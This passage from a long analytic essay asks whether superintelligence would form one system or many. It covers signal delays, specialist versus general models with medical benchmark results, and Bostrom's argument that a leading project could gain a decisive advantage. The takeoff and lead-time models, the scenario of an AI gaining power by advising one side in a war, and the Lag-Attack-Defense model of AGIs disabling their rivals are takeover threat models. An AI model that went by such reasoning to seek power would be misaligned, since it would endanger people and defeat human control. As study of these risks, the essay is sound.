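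He goes further and says that if all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together be an agency in his broad sense. This seems too generous. Two countries can both value national glory above everything and go to war because of it. Even people who want exactly the same result may need a way to coordinate, as drivers do in choosing which side of the road to use. By List and Pettit's test, common values would give the world goals, but it would still need a way to form a common view and act on it.

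The claim that there will be one AI is therefore separate from the claim that there will be one authority. A single model could do most of the world's office work while nearly two hundred governments continued to disagree. A world republic could be a singleton whether it used thousands of different AI systems or none. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This forecast is about authority, so someone who expects many superintelligences can accept it.

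### The size of a fast mind

One instance of a very fast mind could not span the planet and still think as a unit, although a single authority could cover it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface. To a mind a million times faster than ours, that would seem like 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and a reply would take as long again. Better cables wouldn't help much, because even a signal that went straight through the Earth at the full speed of light would seem to take nearly 12 hours.

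A human brain gives some idea of how close together the parts of one mind need to be. It is about 15 centimetres long, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal can cross it in roughly 1.25 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore be 250 kilometres across, and signals would cross it as quickly as they cross a brain. A machine that thought 100 times faster could be only 2.5 kilometres across for the delay to stay the same relative to its speed of thought.

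| Speed-up | How long a signal to the far side of the Earth would seem to take | Largest machine as tightly connected as a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 250 kilometres |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 2.5 kilometres |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 25 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 25 centimetres |

These sizes are rough. Many nerve fibres are much slower than the fastest ones, so a mind could perhaps be ten times larger and still work as one system. Today's models are far from the bottom of the table. They run at 16 to 40 times the speed of human speech, so the delay seems like 1.6 to 4 seconds, about as annoying as the lag on a bad satellite call.

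A planetary system that thought a million times faster than us would have to let its parts make most decisions themselves. Its parts in Singapore could do more than two days' worth of thinking before an answer arrived from the other side of the world. Human organisations have coped with much longer delays. European governments ruled colonies by letters that took months, but they had to give their governors and generals a lot of freedom, which sometimes caused problems. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they hadn't yet heard that their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent two weeks earlier.

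Copies of one model would have an advantage over those generals, because each could often predict what the others would decide. But as the copies learned from different experiences, their predictions about one another would get worse. At a million times human speed, a year without updates would give them a million years of experience in which to diverge.

The problem is much worse between stars, where a question and its answer can take years even at the speed of light. Clark describes a proposal by the research organisation Forethought to send a copy of one "nightwatchman" superintelligence with every probe that leaves the solar system. Each copy would be powerful enough to enforce a few universal rules in its colony, such as respect for property and a ban on creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and it would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy too. Every colony would then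 have the same law without anyone having to send orders. However, identical copies could all fail in the same way. Letting them learn separately would reduce that risk, but over centuries they might come to interpret the law differently.

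## One general system or many specialised ones

The architect's planner in the previous section sent its calculations, drawings and budget to three different models. Superintelligence might likewise develop as separate systems for medicine, science, administration and defence. But a single model could do all three jobs under different instructions, much as one chatbot now helps people with both tax returns and poems. The outcome depends on how much better a specialist would be at its own job and how much each additional specialist would cost to build.

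### Superintelligence one field at a time

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, explain that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and are useless outside it. They give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples. Most definitions of superintelligence exclude such systems because they lack breadth. Erler and Müller imagine people consulting different AI advisers about money, health and morals, and perhaps using the moral adviser to help balance the others' advice. They aren't sure this arrangement could last, since general AI might arrive soon afterwards.

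K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a much fuller version. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people want services from AI, such as a translation or an aircraft design, and that no single service needs every ability. He called the whole set *comprehensive AI services*. It would work roughly like this:

1. A customer asks for something, say a plan for a chemical plant.
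2. A coordinating service splits the request into tasks and sends each one to the service that fits it best.
3. If nothing fits, a development service trains a new system for the task and tests it.
4. Independent services look for mistakes in the results before the customer gets the plan.

Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that cover the space. Each service can be narrow, because the development service can always make another one to fill a gap. He says an integrated set of these services would itself be general AI. It differs from the usual picture of general AI mainly because it needs no single agent with goals of its own.

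A service can perform one narrow task and still draw on broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of translation, which would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, although the system would use that knowledge only to translate. So even specialised services might need models trained on a wide range of subjects.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas one general technology, the language model, now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He accepts that this significantly weakens his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. He also concludes that "generality facilitates specialization", meaning that it is easier to make a specialist from a model that already knows a lot than to start from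 nothing.

Microsoft has since adopted the idea of field-specific superintelligence, at least in name. In his 2025 post, Suleyman called for a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people, stay within limits and mostly work on particular problems, including medical ones. Earlier that year, Microsoft had announced progress towards "medical superintelligence". By asking questions and ordering tests, its system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases. Practising doctors got about 20 percent right, though they worked without colleagues, books or search engines.

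Microsoft got its best results by using OpenAI's o3, a general model, with a program that made it play a panel of doctors, one of whom had to challenge the leading diagnosis. On its own, o3 got about 79 percent of the diagnoses right, and this specialisation added a few points.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want the field to stop aiming at general AI altogether. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. They think that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

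1. Human intelligence isn't general, so it is no proof that general intelligence is possible.
2. No learning method is best at every problem.
3. Resources are finite, so effort spent on one task is unavailable for another.
4. Different tasks can interfere with one another inside a single model.
5. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have made dramatic advances.
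6. So the best system for an important task will usually be one that concentrates on it.

**Are humans general?** Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things. One system might still handle every problem that people can, including those in medicine, law and engineering, so the dispute has little bearing on the number of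 AI systems.

**Is any method best at everything?** The premise that none is comes from the "No Free Lunch" theorems of the 1990s, which show that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose you see two binary digits and have to guess the third. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "switch" is right for the other four sequences, so neither is better on average. But if digits usually repeat, the first rule is better. Real fields have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic, and causes that come before their effects. So although no system could be best in every conceivable world, the theorems don't rule out one that is best at both medicine and law in ours.

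With a fixed budget, breadth leaves less to spend on each field. A team with $200 million will probably get a better medical model by spending all of it on medicine, unless training on other subjects helps. But a general model has more customers, so it can attract a bigger budget. If ten fields could each afford a $200 million model, together they could afford a shared one for $2 billion. Even if only a tenth of the shared training went to medicine, medicine would still get $200 million worth, and any benefit it gained from the rest would cost nothing extra.

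Tasks sometimes interfere with each other during training. Training changes the same weights for every task, and a change that improves one can make another worse, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can also help each other. Many large models reduce interference by sending each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, known as experts. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation, which is fair, but the experts are all parts of one model that came from one training run. The experts also don't have to correspond to human professions. In an early translation model that Drexler describes, they specialised in odd features of grammar and meaning.

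Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, but their own goal is AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They call this Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, and they would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills, so it isn't a fixed collection of experts. Most people would call such a system general. Goldfeder and colleagues object to that word, and they also expect such adaptability to require several kinds of model working together.

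### What specialists would miss

Specialised systems look better if little of what a system learns in one field is useful in another. Roger Schank, an AI researcher, makes this argument in Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, a survey of 32 researchers. A program that handicaps horse races needs a lot of knowledge about racing, he says, but most of it wouldn't help the program run a business. About 58 percent of those surveyed expected AI to remain fragmented, but their most common reason was competition between owners, which would keep even identical systems separate.

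Schank is right about facts, since knowing which horses run well on wet grass doesn't help anyone run a bakery. But skills such as estimating odds from thin evidence, or noticing when someone has a reason to lie, are useful in both betting and baking. A medical model needs them too, along with enough statistics to read a clinical trial and enough ordinary knowledge to realise that a patient who works nights may be taking his pills at the wrong time. Separate models for each field would each have to learn all of this.

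Many problems also cross fields. Twenty fields form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody would build a specialist for each. For example, whether a hospital should close a small maternity ward depends on obstetrics, employment law, the budget and the local roads. An obstetrics system could report accurately that few births there have complications, and a transport system that the next hospital is 40 minutes away. But the decision might depend on how many of those complications become fatal within 40 minutes, and neither system would work that out unless somebody asked.

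The planner would send questions to the specialists. To do this well, it needs a fair amount of knowledge about every field, and it has to detect bad answers and choose between conflicting ones. If it can do this for almost any problem, it is already close to being a general system, and the specialists are more like its tools.

Drexler thinks a planner needs much less than this. He argues that managing a chemical plant overlaps only a little with the organic chemistry, finance and engineering that go into it, so there is little to gain from merging them. Human organisations partly support his view, since a hospital director doesn't need to know how to perform surgery. But the director can question the surgeons, who share her language and much of her education, whereas AlphaZero can't explain its chess moves. Specialised systems would need a good deal of general knowledge to explain their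 work to a planner and understand its questions.

### Tests in mathematics, protein science and medicine

In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35. The problems were different from the previous year's, and Google had adapted Gemini by giving it extra training on proofs.

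General models have since moved on to research problems. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic models have both produced candidate refutations of a well-known hypothesis about how long computers need to solve certain problems. They give no results for specialised systems on the same problems. Narrow software still has a role, because many of the new manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a simple program check every step.

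Protein science, by contrast, has favoured specialised systems. At a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. Those rivals were also built for proteins, so the result shows the value of a good specialised design, but not how a general model would have done. There is reason to expect a specialised system to keep its lead, because the task is to turn a string of amino acids into a set of positions in space, and training on law reports and novels probably helps very little with that.

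The most direct comparisons come from medicine, where some studies test a general model against a copy given extra medical training. Google's MedGemma, for example, is a medical version of its general model Gemma 3. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) reports that at 4 billion weights, the medical version did better in most of eight specialties, with gains in diagnostic accuracy of 0.241 in kidney medicine and 0.102 in neurology. At 27 billion weights, it had no advantage in either. One plausible reason is that a larger model has already learned much of the medicine from its general training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical research, finds that specialised models do about as well as the general ones they came from.

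Other tests compare the best available models of each kind. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses recent clinical cases, which are less likely to be in the models' training data. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) uses photographs of wounds that the models had not seen. *Medmarks* (2026) combines many medical benchmarks and reports how often each model beats the others.

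| Test | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| *LiveMedBench*, best of each kind | Baichuan M3: 25.6% | GPT-5.2: 39.2% |
| *LiveMedBench*, smaller models | MedGemma 27B: 5.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 6.4% |
| *Medmarks*, first test set | Baichuan-M2: 0.552 | Qwen3 30B: 0.559 |
| *Medmarks*, second test set | Baichuan-M2: 0.476 | Qwen3 30B: 0.413 |

On the wound photographs, ChatGPT scored 72.5 percent and Claude 62.1 percent, both ahead of the specialised models, and neither version of MedGemma beat Gemma 3. These results show what a hospital would get by buying the best model of either kind. They don't isolate the effect of specialising, because the leading general models are probably far larger and far more expensive to train.

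Small specialised models can still beat general ones at a well-defined task. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) tests how well models assign standard diagnosis labels to patients' notes. Two medical models with 7 and 8 billion weights beat the best general model on every measure, and medical models gained most on rare diagnoses. Unlike the general models, the medical models had trained on this exact task, and any hospital could give its own model the same advantage.

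Extra training can also make a model worse in some ways. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes general models that researchers trained further on German medical text. The 7-billion-weight version became much better at German medical tests, but the adapted models started to mix languages and write longer responses.

Nearly all of these medical models began as general ones, so the tests show how much adapting a model helps but very little about building one for medicine from the start.

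### How many systems would be worth building?

Someone who builds a specialised system has to recover its cost before something better replaces it. This happens if

*g* × *V* × *T* ≥ *C*

Here *V* is the value of a year's AI use in the field, *g* is the gain over the best alternative, *T* is the number of years the gain lasts, and *C* is the cost of building the system.

Suppose hospitals get $10 billion worth of use from AI each year, and a specialised system would be 5 percent better, an improvement worth $500 million a year. The specialised system would pay for itself in about two weeks if it could be made by adapting a general model for $20 million, but would take four years if it needed a separate training run costing $2 billion.

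Even a four-year payback is too favourable to the separate run, because it compares the new model with an unadapted general model. If the cheap adaptation already gives the hospitals 5 percent, a separate model that also gives 5 percent adds nothing. If the separate model gives 7 percent, the extra 2 percent is worth $200 million a year, and the run takes ten years to pay for itself.

The gain is unlikely to last that long. In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg announced a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tests. Baichuan-M2 beats the older general model it was built from, but a newer general model narrowly beats it on one of the two test sets in *Medmarks*.

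The number of systems worth building depends on how large the fields are. Suppose that the largest is worth $50 billion a year, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. Suppose also that an adapted version gains 5 percent over the shared general model, a separate training run gains a further 5 percent over the adapted version, and each advantage lasts a year. Then adapting is worthwhile in any field worth at least $400 million a year, which includes the 125 largest. A separate run is worthwhile only in a field worth at least $40 billion a year, which includes only the largest.

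| What changes | Fields that repay an adapted version | Fields that repay their own training run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 | 1 |
| A separate run costs $200 million | 125 | 12 |
| A separate run's further gain is 25 percent | 125 | 6 |
| Both advantages last four years | 500 | 5 |
| Every field is ten times larger | 1,250 | 12 |

All of these numbers are invented, but adapted versions greatly outnumber separate models in every row. The main reason is that a shared model lets many fields split the largest cost. Ten separate runs at $2 billion each would cost $20 billion, while one run and ten adaptations would cost $2.2 billion. We should therefore expect a few base models, each with many adapted versions. (How many base models there are also depends on competition between companies and on governments that want a national supplier, which later sections take up.)

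Separate models make the most sense where training is cheap and general knowledge helps little. AlphaFold 2 meets both conditions. It has fewer than 100 million weights, and its training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores. A model this cheap to train doesn't need a $40 billion market to justify its cost.

Running costs can also favour a small specialist model. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* reports that one pass of GPT-5 over 1,514 patient notes cost more than $40, or about 2.6 cents a note. At that rate, a health service with 100 million notes a year would spend $2.6 million annually, and an equally accurate small model that cost a tenth as much to run would save it over $2 million. That would justify a modest adaptation but is far too little to fund a new base model. The saving would shrink quickly if running costs kept falling at the fourfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

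Defence is a harder case because the data are secret. An army can't send its war plans to a company's servers, but it can run and adapt a copy of the company's model in its own locked data centre. It would need a separate training run only if it distrusted the base model, for example because someone might have hidden a flaw in the weights. A separate run might then be worth $2 billion to the army, even if the new model were no more capable.

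Adaptation could also become so easy that counting versions stops being useful. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because it consists of giving a general model different instructions. That takes almost no effort, and anyone can undo it in a second. A superintelligence that learned as quickly as Goldfeder and colleagues hope might specialise in a hospital's records in the morning and a shipping company's contracts in the afternoon, without anyone building a second system.

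## The argument that the first system would become the only one

A market with a few base models would still contain several superintelligences, unless one of them got rid of the others. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the best-known argument that one would. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the chapter, which comes down to five premises:

1. One project reaches rapid self-improvement before any other.
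2. Its lead becomes very large before a rival gets there.
3. That lead gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
4. It uses the advantage to stop its rivals.
5. The result lasts.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. The fourth premise is separate because a project could have this advantage and choose not to use it. If all five premises are true, the world becomes a singleton, with one authority that nobody can overrule.

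If you gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the conclusion would have only a 33 percent chance. In practice, people rarely doubt all five equally. Grace notes that those who reject the conclusion often do so because they don't believe a single project could overtake the world in less than a month.

### How explosive would the takeoff be?

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or more. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely.

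Bostrom's reasoning starts from a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

*Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose that a system's quality doubles every 18 months while people put in a constant amount of effort. Each doubling adds twice as much quality as the one before, for the same work, so recalcitrance must halve every time. Now suppose that the AI starts to help. At first it contributes as much as all the people together, and its contribution then grows in proportion to its quality, *x*. If *x* starts at 1 and we measure time in months, this gives

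*dx/dt* = (ln 2 / 18) × *x* × (1 + *x*)

The 1 in the bracket is human effort and the *x* is the AI's effort. Quality now doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad reports the same figures for Bostrom's model.

Thorstad accepts that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth could stay explosive long enough to leave us far behind. World population, for example, grew so fast in the mid-20th century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion.

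He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with far more money and people.

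The figures for chips weaken Bostrom's argument less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more research effort than the last. If AI followed the same pattern, its progress would speed up whenever a doubling in quality raised total research effort by more than 14 percent. An AI that did most of the research, and contributed in proportion to its quality, would raise it by much more than that.

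But AI may not follow the same pattern. Fifty years of doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about 33 million, and Thorstad asks in what sense AI could have become 33 million times more intelligent. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, he thinks ever larger improvements in hardware have produced ever smaller gains in intelligence, which would mean that recalcitrance has been rising. Once an AI does all of its own research, each doubling takes half as long as the last if recalcitrance halves, the same time if it stays constant, and twice as long if it doubles. Nobody has measured which of these describes AI research, partly because there is no agreed way to measure *x*.

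Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the first premise. He disputes growth by several orders of magnitude, but a project might get a decisive lead from much less. The levelling-off he expects would still matter, because a rival that reached the same plateau two months later would have caught up, leaving the leader only a short time to use its advantage.

### Can a short lead become a long one?

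Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom's book. In it, each project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the next project. Each project reaches the *crossover point*, where the AI's own work starts to drive most of its improvement, after nine months. So the leader reaches superintelligence when its rival is still three months short of the crossover point. Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

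If the rival is two months behind, it would pass the crossover in month 11 and reach superintelligence in month 14. How much those two months matter depends on how steeply quality is rising. The table uses the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, in which quality would become infinite after two years.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's quality | Rival's quality, two months behind | How many times better the leader is |
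|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 21 | 8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 23 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 23.9 | 240 | 11.4 | 21 |

If quality doubled every twelve months, the leader would always be 1.12 times as good as its rival. A short lead can therefore turn into an enormous gap only if growth is hyperbolic, and most of that gap would open in the last few weeks before something stops the growth.

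The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull ahead like this. Grace quotes his recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of overall design make a huge difference over another, and that getting many details right mattered more. Details come from many people in many places, and a rival can copy or rediscover them one at a time.

In a guest passage for Grace's summary, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano started from how technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so the rest of the world eventually overtakes it. The group usually sells its technology long before then, because the technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive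 to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

Budgets have grown since 2014. A budget of $1 billion would have to be multiplied ten thousand times to reach $10 trillion, but a company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold gain. Christiano also suggested that a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world. He thought this unlikely too, because other people would see it coming.

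Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a testable version of Christiano's view. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than today. If he is right, the leader's rivals would already have had years of powerful AI in their factories, laboratories and armies by the time anyone built a superintelligence. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

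Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepted most of this but argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could still win. He assumes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that at several points in the last 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered the rest of the world. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when steamships had iron hulls, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If change comes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be just as decisive.

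Kokotajlo replies to Christiano that the leader doesn't have to out-research everyone else combined, because it can use everyone else's published work and keep its own secret. Suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year, the leader secretly discovers another 10, and the runner-up secretly discovers 8. After three years the leader has 300 ideas and the runner-up has 294. The leader's advantage grows by two ideas a year, although it discovered only a tenth of the ideas it has.

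A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew his claim that a leader could probably keep a lead of months or years throughout the takeoff. When most progress is public, a lead measured in time shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the stock of secret ideas grows just as quickly. In the same example, the runner-up gains 98 ideas a year, so it can make up the missing six in about three weeks. If everyone's research then goes ten times faster, catching up takes two days.

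He kept the rest of the argument. He still thought that a lead of that length would be decisive if a project could maintain it, and that a company with about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably win. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore about how much of the extra progress would be private. The lead can grow as in the table above if one company's AI does most of the work on its own successor and the company publishes nothing, but not if thousands of organisations use similar AI and share what they learn.

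### From a lead to control of the world

In *the free world must prevail*, an essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition beat the Iraqi army in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The Iraqis could understand the coalition's weapons, but these were better than their own and included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

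The war shows that a side with a moderate technical advantage can win a battle very one-sidedly, but dominating the world would be much harder. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition didn't try to occupy the country. When America invaded and occupied it in 2003, it won the conventional war in weeks and then fought insurgents for years. A leader seeking world domination would have to deal with several nuclear powers at once, some of which keep missiles on submarines so they can retaliate even after losing everything on land. To have a decisive advantage, it would need to find those submarines, disable their missiles, or persuade their owners not to fire.

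Readers of Grace's summary discuss a closer parallel, the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Cortés and Pizarro each arrived with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. One reader objects that smallpox was a large part of why the Spaniards won, and another that many local rebels joined them, mistakenly expecting to benefit. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could use local rebels too, by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. These cases show that the stronger side doesn't have to supply all the force itself. They also show that success depends heavily on the victims being divided and unprepared, which Christiano expects a gradual takeoff to prevent.

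Whether a large lead brings dominance could also depend on who holds it. Grace points out that even a model that did more valuable work than all of humanity would not dominate anything if it was working for rival customers. Christiano adds that AI seems better suited to making things than to fighting. He thinks that if a company became very rich from AI, a government would be more likely to seize its assets by force than to be conquered by it. Kokotajlo thinks this gives too little weight to the company's other options. It might use AI to help with lobbying and political campaigns, and gain control of its own government without a fight.

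Rival governments would respond while the leader was still building its advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI work and build an economic advantage, then a military one. It therefore predicts that China will watch American AI development very closely. If the leader took two years to turn better software into better weapons, its rivals would have that time to notice, steal the model weights, sabotage the data centres or threaten war.

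### An advantage that nobody used

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to stop the Soviet programme. This is a historical counterexample to the claim that a leader with a decisive advantage would use it.

America's nuclear monopoly is only a counterexample if the advantage was decisive, and Grace's readers disagree about that. One thinks America could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and dominated the world. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that its fighters and anti-aircraft guns might have stopped many of the bombers. America also had only 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later. A few dozen bombs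 of that size would have killed an enormous number of people but might not have defeated the Red Army, which could have overrun western Europe in response.

America's nuclear monopoly is awkward for Bostrom's argument whether or not it was decisive. If it was, at least one leader had a decisive advantage and declined to use it. If it wasn't, a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon ever made was not enough to dominate the world. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI might change the balance between nations, calls it implausible that several groups could each hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. Anyone who agrees should probably conclude that America's advantage wasn't decisive.

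Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage, and Grace's readers point to one reason, attitudes to risk. Suppose that an actor values its present position at *N*, victory at *W* and a failed attack at *F*, and that it has a probability *p* of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that it attacks if

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*

Let *N* be 100 and *F* be 0. A government that already runs a rich country might value world domination at only 110, because its leaders would live much as before and would feel guilty about committing mass murder. It would attack only if its chance of winning were above 91 percent. An AI that wanted to convert as much matter as possible into something might value domination at 10,000, and would attack if its chance of winning were above 1 percent.

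The AI would also have to consider that a rival it leaves alone may eventually overtake it and attack, which lowers *N*. American planners had the same worry in the 1940s and still didn't attack, but a government has voters, allies, generals and scientists who can object. A group of identical AI instances might have fewer objectors, though 24 of the 38 Gemini instances that noticed cheating in the simulated conference objected to it.

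This reasoning assumes an AI with huge ambitions and no scruples. An AI that did what its makers wanted would be only as willing to take over the world as they were. Kokotajlo suggests that people with an aligned superintelligence might decline to do so and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. That would still stop rivals, so the fourth premise could be true even if the leader were fairly benevolent.

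The premise that the result would last is the least tested of the five. Human empires have fallen to outside enemies, rebellions, and disputes over succession. A superintelligence that had disarmed everyone would have no strong outside enemies, and it wouldn't need an heir because it could copy itself. One of Grace's readers objects that the superintelligence could never be sure of finding every small AI that was hiding or had left on a spacecraft. Another answers that it wouldn't need to, because it could tolerate any number of other systems as long as none had enough computing power to threaten it. Its own copies might be a greater danger, since copies that learn separately can develop different goals.

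### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Bostrom's premises don't tell us how long a lead is long enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to answer this with a simple model of two AGIs that plan strategically and seek power. Each goes through a takeoff, which they define a little differently from Bostrom. It starts when the AGI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The model has four quantities:

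- *Takeoff time (TT):* how long that takes.
- *Lag time (LT):* how long after the first AGI the second one starts its takeoff.
- *Attack time (AT):* how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time (DT):* how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AGI attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, and always fails against one that has. (The word "permanently" builds Bostrom's fifth premise into the model.) The first AGI can attack at time TT + AT, and the second has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. So only one actor remains if

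TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. With a lag of 15 days, the defence is ready 25 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, five days before the attack, and both AGIs survive. With a lag of 120 days, the defence is ready on day 130, 100 days too late. The outcome changes at a lag of 20 days.

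Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with probabilities. Three quantities can come in six possible orders. In their example, you are confident that the lag will be a matter of months while attack and defence take days, with defence about half as long as attack. You might then assign these probabilities:

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does only one actor remain? |
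|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, so does their sum. The four rows where this happens add up to 0.92. When the attack takes longest, the order alone doesn't show whether it takes longer than the lag and defence combined. For example, a 30-day attack finishes before a 20-day lag plus a 15-day defence, but not before a 15-day lag plus a 10-day defence. The true figure is therefore between 0.92 and 1.

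The number depends entirely on the invented probabilities. In another of their examples, the attack takes 30 days on average, the lag 15 and the defence 3, with a few days' uncertainty about each. The chance that only one actor remains is then about 0.3 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that long lags and slow defences are fairly likely. Their main evidence about defence comes from computer security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have time to find one at random. The defender has a 1 percent chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. Even if the defender fixes 90 flaws, an attacker who finds five has about a 42 percent chance that at least one still works. But once the defender has fixed all 100, the attacker can't get in, however long it searches. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides put in little effort,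 but it may shift to defenders as both put in more. A superintelligent defender might be able to put in a great deal.

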